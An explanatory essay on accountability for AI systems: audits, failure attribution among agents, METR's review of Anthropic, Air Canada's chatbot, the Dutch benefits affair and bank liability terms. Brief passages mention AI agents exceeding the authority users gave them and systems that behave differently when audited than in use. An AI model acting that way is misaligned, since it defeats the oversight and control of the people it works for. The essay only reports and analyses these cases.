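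The definition is meant to apply to AI systems, so Beckers assumes that a system is in control whenever its program runs correctly. This condition is far weaker than the ability to choose otherwise, which Porter and colleagues require for moral responsibility. Beckers also sets aside role responsibility, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on a ship. A lender may well have this kind of responsibility for its scoring system's mistakes.

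### Failures in teams of AI agents

All these calculations require knowing how the parts of a system affect one another. This is easy to work out for three checks and a simple rule, but much harder if one AI agent fetches the applicant's records, another checks them and a third writes the decision. The investigator may then have only a long log of the agents' messages to work from.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the fault in such logs. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of agents. Three experts labelled the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

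The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. The best result for steps was 8.77% on the hand-built system in the dataset. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is easier because a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

These percentages come from models that are now old, and current ones may do much better. But in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an October comparison on the same dataset, every method was still markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

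Researchers have also improved the tests. *ReCast* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. The dataset's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so the labels rest on an experiment and not just on expert opinion. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the correct answer to the original task in its tests, which makes them more like a loan dispute, where nobody knows the correct answer.

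A correct label still doesn't establish who was responsible. Suppose the first agent fetches the wrong payment record and the second, which is meant to catch such errors, misses it. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the refusal, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both agents degree 1. Who&When would name only the first agent, because its mistake came earlier. If different companies supplied the two agents, that convention would favour the second company.

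An investigator could also change one step and run the system again, rather than just reading the log. Mahale uses an artificial four-step chain to show how this can go wrong. The second step retrieves a record, the fourth acts on it, and the first and third do nothing useful. If the investigator redoes the first step and reruns everything after it, the retrieval may come out differently by chance. On average, the result changes exactly as much as if the investigator had redone the retrieval itself, so the useless first step looks as important as the decisive retrieval step.

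The solution is to repeat the later steps with the same random choices as the original run. The useless steps then correctly show no effect. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval also appears to have no effect, because its direct and indirect effects cancel out.

Two reasonable rules for identifying the responsible step can also give different results. One rule selects the step at which the outcome became inevitable, and the other selects the step that made the most difference. They gave different results in 52 of 60 runs of Mahale's chain.

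Mahale had no live system to test, so it is unclear how often these problems arise in practice. The advice that a system needs to record where its random choices came from is still sensible, though the AI Act doesn't require it. Engineers have to plan for this record in advance, which takes little effort, because they can't add it afterwards.

### A complete trace without reasons

Such investigations begin after something has gone wrong. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) warns that without a way to intervene, traceability only lets people reconstruct what happened. Azarang would add a check when an organisation decides to release a new version of a system.

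Azarang writes about software teams in which AI agents produce most of the code and people decide what to release. Traceability lets such a team see how its tests, versions and approvals relate to one another. A release is justifiable if the evidence available at the time supported it, and a check for justifiability can show that it did not.

In one case, a team had a full set of tests and an automatic gate to block bad releases. The gate let a release through even though the field for the tested version was empty in all 14 test records. No one could tell from those records what had been tested.

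A release is justifiable only if the team tested the exact version in use, including its instructions, tools and settings, and someone with the authority to approve that version did so after seeing the test results and before the release. Suppose the software company tests version 7 on Monday and changes a weight on Tuesday to make version 8. On Wednesday, a manager approves version 8 based on Monday's report. The audit trail could contain all these events, with every fingerprint intact, even though nobody has tested version 8.

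Few companies could run this check with the records their tools keep by default. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI models and found none that automatically records a fingerprint of a system's full configuration. Of the 27 AI platforms, 16 record a version number by default, but the system can change while the number stays the same. On Vercel, for example, a team can send requests to a different model without changing the deployment's identity. Only 8 of the 27 automatically record who approved a release and when, compared with 13 of the 20 platforms for ordinary software.

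Better records would fix this, but Azarang deliberately set conditions that don't cover whether the person who approved a release gave it any thought. An audit trail has a space for the reason, and a manager can fill it with "meets policy". Suppose a manager approves the address rule with those words after version 8 has passed all its tests. The lender can trace the applicant's 2 points for two years at an address back to that approval, but someone would have to ask the manager whether they had considered people who move for work.

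## Auditability and what audits change

The manager who approved the address rule might have to answer that question in an audit, an independent check against stated criteria. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that a system can be auditable even if no one can explain it, although explanations help.

An auditor needs records of a model's decisions, even when the model is easy to read. With 5,000 past applications and the decision on each, an auditor can count the applicants a lender's neural network refused, although nobody can read the network. If the lender used an easily read formula with three weights but deleted its logs every month, the auditor couldn't tell whether it had applied the formula.

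### What the loan records could reveal

Suppose an auditor looks at applicants who earn €2,000 a month and have never missed a payment. Their income gives them 4 points, so they need one year at their current address to reach 5. Someone who moved to the country six months ago can't meet that requirement, so the lender refuses every such recent arrival at this income, however reliably they pay.

Suppose 100 people who arrived within the past year and 500 long-term residents applied at this income with clean records. Suppose also that 50 of the residents had moved house within the year. The lender refused all 100 recent arrivals and 50 of the residents, so the refusal rates were 100% and 10%.

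The lender could have given each recent arrival a faithful explanation, such as, "Your score was 4.5. With another six months at your address, we would have approved you." An applicant cannot tell from this that the lender refused everyone else in the same position. The pattern also disappears among applicants with clean records who earn €2,500 or more, because their income alone gives them 5 points. A lender that showed the auditor only those applicants would look fair.

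The gap doesn't prove that the lender did anything wrong, since recent arrivals might repay less often. An auditor could suggest approving a small random sample of them to find out.

### What the auditor needs

To audit the lender properly, an auditor would need:

- criteria that determine whether refusal rates of 100% and 10% count as a failure or just a difference
- access to the applications, the model and the people who approved it, including the cases the lender would rather not show
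- independence, so that the lender can't choose the conclusions
- competence in both statistics and the rules on lending
- publication of the findings, or at least a forum that receives them and can use them
- follow-up, in which someone goes back to see whether the lender changed the address rule.

It is hard to get all of these from one auditor. The lender's own staff have the best access and the least independence.

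*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how to use that access well. An internal audit team first establishes what a system is for and whom it could harm. It then identifies who is involved in building the system, collects their documents, tests the system and weighs the results against the organisation's principles. The team can do all this before launch, so it could find the problem with the address rule before any recent arrivals applied.

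Raji and colleagues present internal audits as a complement to external ones, partly because internal auditors share their employer's interests. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders don't find internal audits credible and rarely see the results. External auditors are more independent, but they may arrive after deployment, when a faulty system has already harmed people.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance in most of the listed high-risk areas, including credit scoring. The software company could therefore put its scoring system on the market without an outside audit. This differs from the account by Verma and colleagues, who describe outside bodies as evaluating high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education.

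Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The main ones would work like this for the lender's neural network:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in time at the address |
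| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations | Search systematically for small changes that turn an approval into a refusal |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Discover that the past loans included very few recent arrivals |

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access can miss rare failures, because they see only how the model responds to the inputs they think to try. Companies worry that white-box access will leak their models, but they could let auditors run tests on company computers without copying the weights. Black-box access is still enough for some important checks. For example, an auditor can calculate refusal rates from the applications and decisions alone.

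### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography offers another way to check a model that its owner wants to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for using such proofs in audits of machine learning.

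Suppose the software company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, so that it can't swap them later without detection. It then wants to prove that these weights, applied to the applicant's facts, give a score of 3. A program rewrites the calculation as a series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. The company has to prove that it knows secret values *w* for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

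Here *C* is the circuit, *x* is the public input (the applicant's facts and the fingerprint), *w* contains the weights, and *y* is the public result, the score of 3.

In many modern systems, the company's program encodes the steps of the calculation as a polynomial, and the auditor's program checks the polynomial's value at a few points. Two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a limited number of points, so a false calculation is very unlikely to pass. Neural networks contain some steps that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For these steps, the company proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct answers.

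Although the proof keeps the weights secret, the results may reveal them. If three applicants with sufficiently different circumstances pooled their facts and scores, they could solve three equations to recover all three weights of the lender's formula. The technique is therefore more useful for a large model.

Companies can also prove claims about groups of decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an earlier system that checks fairness measures without revealing the model or its data. With a similar system, the lender could prove that refusal rates for recent arrivals and other applicants differ by less than 5 percentage points in a given set of records.

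But the proof wouldn't show that the set was complete. The lender could leave out everyone who earns less than €2,500, and the calculation would still be correct. The proof also wouldn't show that the applicant really missed a payment, or that 5 percentage points is the right limit. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this, since they treat proofs as evidence that an auditor uses to judge compliance.

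Scaramuzza and colleagues also mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. A lender could similarly prove things about a fair model and use another one for real applicants. Requiring a proof for every decision would prevent this but could be expensive, so an auditor might check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of decisions came from the wrong model, the chance of catching at least one in *n* checks would be about

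1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the lender's decisions came from the wrong model, an auditor would catch the lender about 63% of the time with 100 checks and about 95% of the time with 300. This works only if the lender can't predict which decisions the auditor will pick. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional audits on demand, and that less computationally demanding methods may be enough in other cases.

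### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws anywhere to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems. As Langley explains in *NYC Local Law 144*, employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must commission an audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

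These audits centre on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the employer may still be breaking discrimination law.

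For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18, less than 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. The 373 employers without a posted audit had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether such an employer has no covered tool or is hiding its results.

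The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

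The department had also received only two complaints in two years, which is weak evidence that candidates were satisfied. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and operators directed only three of them correctly. Many candidates also had no reason to call. According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, so applicants often didn't know that a tool was screening them.

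The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. There is some reason for caution, because by April 2026 the city had only partially implemented the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI (City & State, 2026). Agencies were still self-reporting their AI tools, and some risk assessments were still voluntary.

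Penalties under Local Law 144 start at $500. A large employer that expects an embarrassing impact ratio might reasonably risk a penalty rather than publish the ratio.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had much more control over its own system. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more fairly.

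The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable kind of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, much like the lender's formula. Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant, and the developers left out obvious sources of discrimination such as gender and nationality. They tested it for bias anyway and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. They then weighted some past cases more heavily in training, which reduced the difference.

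In 2023 the city tried the adjusted Smart Check model on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers did, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project.

The developers could see how each characteristic contributed to a score and had tested the model for bias before launch, but they still needed results from real applicants to learn whom it would wrongly flag. One plausible reason for the change is that new applicants differed from the people the city had previously investigated, whose cases supplied the training data.

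Of these cases, this is also the clearest example of testing changing what an organisation did, and nobody had to fine the city. It had decided beforehand what the pilot should achieve, measured the results, and was willing to give up a project it had spent years on. A council representing welfare recipients had objected that the city shouldn't treat applicants as suspects at all, and a better result in the pilot would not have answered that objection.

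### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders examine the information and report their conclusions. Its conditions for evaluators included expertise and independence, and it said they should hold no equity in the company.

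In its first big assessment under this approach, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data it received, which included training metrics, computing power, forecasts and test scores for internal models.

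In Casper and colleagues' terms, this was unusually deep outside-the-box access. But METR didn't even have black-box access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received permission to try them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

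Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them.

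METR also compared Anthropic's public account with its private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

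A speed-up of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence could be true and still mislead readers. The lender's letter that mentioned only the missed payment had the same fault. In this case METR, an outsider, noticed the problem because it could read both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That is a serious criticism, though Anthropic set the threshold itself.

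METR was only partly independent because Anthropic controlled which evidence the public saw, although METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. This was still an improvement on a smaller review of another part of the same risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review used only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. METR has also been careful about the word "audit", writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

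A forum with more authority soon became involved when Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

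Byrne argues that commercial secrecy may justify keeping the evidence from the public but not from a parliamentary committee. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in CK's case, but it was interpreting a law that bound the company, whereas Byrne's letters were requests.

### Audits with and without consequences

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, describes how audits fit into a chain of accountability in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024). Organisations disclose information, independent evaluators use it, and their findings lead to consequences, which might come from regulators, customers or the courts, for example through liability. In NTIA's view, disclosure and evaluation contribute to accountability but don't achieve it until someone holds the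 organisation responsible. NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent audits of high-risk AI systems.

Under Local Law 144, the chain broke in several places. Most employers the students checked disclosed nothing, the department missed problems in the audits it did review, and the law set no consequence for a bad impact ratio. METR's assessment of Anthropic got much further along the chain, because an evaluator saw private information and published a criticism. But on 4 December a parliamentary committee was still asking to see the evidence.

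Audits can still lead to changes without sanctions. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of a small sample of staff and, in summarizing it, counted a missing answer as a "no". METR published a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, though no regulator had ordered them.

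The evidence from facial analysis is stronger. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

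The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since Amazon and Kairos may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the audit. But being named in public very likely affected the first three. The researchers needed only black-box access, and they published results that customers and journalists could easily understand.

Penalties might make some audits worse. If every problem an auditor finds leads to a fine, a company has a reason to limit the auditor's access and avoid investigating its own systems. A company that can fix a problem without punishment may be more willing to let someone look for it. This is a good argument for leniency towards companies that report and correct their mistakes, but leniency doesn't help with those that refuse an audit or ignore the results.

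The lender's response to the audit would depend on why it kept the address rule. If the manager had never thought about recent arrivals, seeing refusal rates of 100% and 10% might be enough to make them change the rule. A manager who already knew about the effect and kept the rule because it was profitable would learn nothing from the audit. But the audit would still inform a regulator, who could use the auditor's figures to order the lender to stop.

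## Accepting responsibility

An audit can show whom the address rule hurt, and a regulator can order the lender to drop it, but logs, proofs and explanations cannot take the place of the lender accepting responsibility. Accepting responsibility is half of the definition of responsible AI, and it depends on what people are willing or forced to do.

Suppose the applicant's missed payment turns out to be a recording error. After the refusal, the applicant took a dearer loan elsewhere and paid €600 more in interest. The lender could accept responsibility in several ways:

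- It could admit fault, by saying that it should have checked the record.
- It could have undertaken in advance to answer. Before scoring anyone, it would have named a manager to explain and review any refusal within two weeks, whoever made the mistake.
- It could compensate the applicant by paying the €600.
- It could correct the mistake, which means changing the record, recalculating the score as 6, offering the loan and looking for similar errors in other customers' records.

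Organisations often do one of these without the others. Companies regularly pay to settle lawsuits while denying that they did anything wrong. An applicant who receives €600 but still has a missed payment on file may get the same refusal from the next lender.

A lender can truthfully admit fault only if there was a fault, but it can promise to answer for a decision, correct it or pay compensation even if everyone was careful. Some philosophers therefore hope that accepting responsibility can close a responsibility gap.

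### A blank check for autonomous weapons

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, respond to an argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow against military robots that choose their own goals. It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war, such as the killing of soldiers who were surrendering.
2. If a robot really chose to kill them, it would be unfair to blame its programmer or commander, who neither made nor controlled that choice.
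3. It would be pointless to blame the robot, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore nobody would be responsible, and armies should not use such robots.

Champagne and Tonkens agree that imposing blame on a commander afterwards would be unfair, but they think a commander could agree to it beforehand. A president or general would take office on the condition of accepting blame, or praise, for whatever the robots did. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the person accepts it without knowing what the robots will do.

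The commander may have no causal connection to a particular killing apart from having agreed to accept responsibility for it. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people can create a connection by agreeing to it, as speakers do when they link the word "chair" to chairs. Scapegoating also assigns blame without a causal link, but the scapegoat has not consented. Champagne and Tonkens compare the commander to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the conduct of junior officers as part of the job.

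The arrangement should also make commanders more careful, since they would face punishment if the robots misbehaved. If nobody is willing to sign, the army shouldn't deploy the robots. A cynic might expect a new officer to sign after each disaster, but Champagne and Tonkens answer that people learn from past ones. Their answer seems optimistic, because the office brings prestige in exchange for the risk, and prestigious jobs rarely lack candidates.

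Their proposal covers only machines that are independent enough to choose their own ends but unable to suffer. A loan-scoring formula doesn't choose its own ends, and when it fails, somebody is usually at fault in the ordinary way. A lender could still borrow the idea by having its head of lending sign to accept responsibility for every score.

### Whether anyone can volunteer for blame

Maximilian Kiener, who defends strict answerability, objects that blame requires fault. Suppose a commander tested the robots as well as anyone could and had good reasons to use them, but they still killed people who were surrendering. Signing a statement that she accepts the blame doesn't mean she did anything wrong. If she had skipped the tests, she would be to blame whether or not she signed.

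Champagne and Tonkens could defend their view by pointing out that the law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault. Kiener replies that such offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, unlike war crimes. The law also tends to place liability for a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, but a commander is not the main beneficiary of a war.

Her consent makes punishing her somewhat fairer, but she gives it once, when she takes the job and can't yet foresee what the robots will do. If she could decide after each incident whether to accept punishment, she would have more control, but the responsibility gap would reopen whenever she declined.

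The objection is convincing about blame, but less so about other burdens that come with an office. A navy might relieve a captain of command after a collision that happened while she was asleep, without anyone having to think worse of her character. The captain comparison therefore supports attaching duties and other burdens to a position better than it supports attaching blame.

Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility could be a "normative power", an ability to create an obligation just by communicating the intention to create it. Promising is the familiar example. Someone who receives a promise gains some control, because they can insist that it be kept or release the promiser from it.

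Kiener thinks people who suffer harm have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an explanation, and perhaps an apology or better precautions, and to be able to decide when that person has done enough. If the facts alone don't make anyone answerable, someone can become answerable by volunteering to take responsibility, even after the harm has happened.

Kiener limits the power to take responsibility to people who took part in developing or using the system. A stranger who took responsibility for the lender's refusals would not help the applicant, who might reasonably feel insulted. Those who do qualify may also decline, so the gap may stay open. To address this, Kiener proposes making answerability a condition of certain jobs, much as Champagne and Tonkens do with blame.

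*AI and Responsibility* changes Kiener's earlier argument and treats the problem as an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. If that is right, accepting responsibility would still be useful. The lender, the software company and the bank that reported the missed payment might all be responsible, and the applicant could write to each of them without getting an answer. If one of them volunteers to take responsibility, the applicant at least knows whom to contact first.

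Another worry is that someone can accept responsibility while doing little to put things right. Suppose the lender's chief executive takes "full responsibility" on television for refusing 100 recent arrivals. Five of them complain, and each receives an explanation, an apology and €500. The lender has spent €2,500, kept the address rule and done nothing for the other 95.

Accepting responsibility demands more of an organisation, and is more useful, when it includes a duty to repair that also covers people who haven't complained. An organisation can take on this duty without admitting fault, just as a shop can replace a broken kettle under guarantee without admitting that it broke it. If the lender put a similar guarantee in its loan terms, applicants could ask a court to enforce it.

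### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. It also linked to a page that ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, flew and applied, and the airline turned him down.

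He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

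An Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said that the airline would update the chatbot. The airline had also offered a C$200 coupon, but it still denied that it owed Moffatt for the consequences of the error.

Constantino (2025) warns in *Accountable AI* that describing AI systems as fully autonomous can help developers and deployers shift responsibility onto machines that have no legal personality. Air Canada lost a case in which it came close to shifting responsibility onto its chatbot in this way.

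Moffatt's record of the conversation and the airline's own policy were enough for the tribunal to decide the case. It didn't need an explanation of the chatbot, and the airline didn't tell it what kind of system the chatbot was. Such evidence won't be enough when the wrong is harder to see than two contradictory statements on one website. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and C$812 is too little to change what an airline does unless many other passengers sue.

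### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a risk model to pick out applications likely to contain errors or fraud. For several years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

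The model was only part of the problem. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects. When they found a mistake, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded the entire allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019 and later acknowledged that it should have rejected it sooner. A better explanation of the risk score might have helped an official notice that an application was harmless, but it wouldn't have changed the repayment rule.

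In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. His party won the election already scheduled for March, and he became prime minister of a new government in January 2022. Some politicians faced greater consequences. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax administration, had resigned in December 2019, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of his party.

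The formal sanctions applied to the tax administration as an institution. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate fraud blacklist. Both fines transferred public money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

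Compensation has come more slowly than the resignation. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, with more for those who could show larger losses. Almost 70,000 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses.

The resignation mattered much less to a parent with a false debt than the correction of the debt and the payment. It showed that a government could lose office over how it treated people, if only briefly. Repairing the damage has taken the ministers' successors years, far longer than the day needed to resign.

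### Banks and their customers' AI agents

A company can also use its terms to assign responsibility to someone else. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) reported that three large US banks had tightened their rules on outside software accessing accounts.

The clause in JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* concerns AI agents that customers use to deal with the bank, not agents that the bank runs. Customers are responsible for errors an agent makes by misinterpreting their instructions, and also if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". If a customer tells an agent to pay a €90 electricity bill and it pays €900, the customer is responsible for the mistake, at least as far as the bank is concerned.

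JPMorgan Chase's website terms broadly resemble a blank check, because the customer takes responsibility in advance for acts that nobody can predict. But Champagne and Tonkens require informed and unforced consent, whereas anyone who opens the bank's website agrees to its terms, even without reading them. The commander in their proposal also has staff and can order tests, unlike a customer. The terms also require an agent to answer truthfully when the bank asks whether it is human, but a customer can't guarantee that it always will.

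JPMorgan Chase has more influence over its own suppliers. In a February letter, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), the bank told its AI suppliers that their systems must meet legal requirements it relies on to fulfil its own duties. An ordinary customer can't expect such a letter to the maker of an agent to have much effect.

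The bank's position has some merit. The bank didn't choose the agent and may be unable to tell a mistaken payment from an intended one. It has also tried to keep agents out. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The clause therefore matters mainly for agents that the bank lets in or fails to detect.

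The terms also don't override the law, and they state that they don't reduce the bank's legal obligations to clients. US law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic payments, but CBA, a trade group for US banks, warns that this protection may not apply to agents. If a customer gives a payment card to another person who then spends more than the customer intended, the customer may have to bear the loss. It is hard to say whether an AI agent counts as such a person. An executive at J.P. Morgan Payments told Tearsheet that "there aren't clean answers quite yet" on who is responsible when an agent follows instructions but gets an unwanted result.

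Other companies divide the risk differently. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America will keep its limits on agents while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. PromptArmor, a firm that tracks vendors' AI liability terms, reports in its blog post *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* that the software company Docker disclaims all liability for what an AI agent does, whereas Splunk appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. Splunk's approach is easier to defend because it leaves the company answerable for what it controls.

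On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shifted these losses to customers.

### Making manufacturers pay

The law can also make a company liable whether or not it accepts responsibility. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer must compensate people for damage caused by a defective product even if it was careful, and it can't exclude this liability by contract.

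The person who suffered the damage still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. With a neural network this could be nearly impossible, so the Directive makes proof easier. Suppose an AI system controls a family's boiler, the boiler overheats, and a fire destroys their furniture. A claim could proceed as follows:

1. The family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a fire report that traces the fire to the boiler.
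2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the boiler was defective.
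4. If the manufacturer does disclose it, the family may still find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link because the system is so complex. The court must then presume whatever they can't prove, as long as they show that it is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The family doesn't have to explain the AI system's technical characteristics to show that proof is too difficult, but they do have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. A court can also presume a defect on other grounds, for instance if the boiler obviously malfunctioned in normal use or didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.

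Some careful manufacturers will probably have to pay for fires they didn't cause. The security researchers' definition of accountability requires a judge who never blames an innocent party, and a court that relies on presumptions can't guarantee that. But liability here is a duty to pay, not a finding of blame, and without it families would bear the cost whenever a product is too complicated to investigate. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly things can go when the burden of proof falls on the people affected. Constantino describes how social security recipients had to prove that an automated system had miscalculated their debts.

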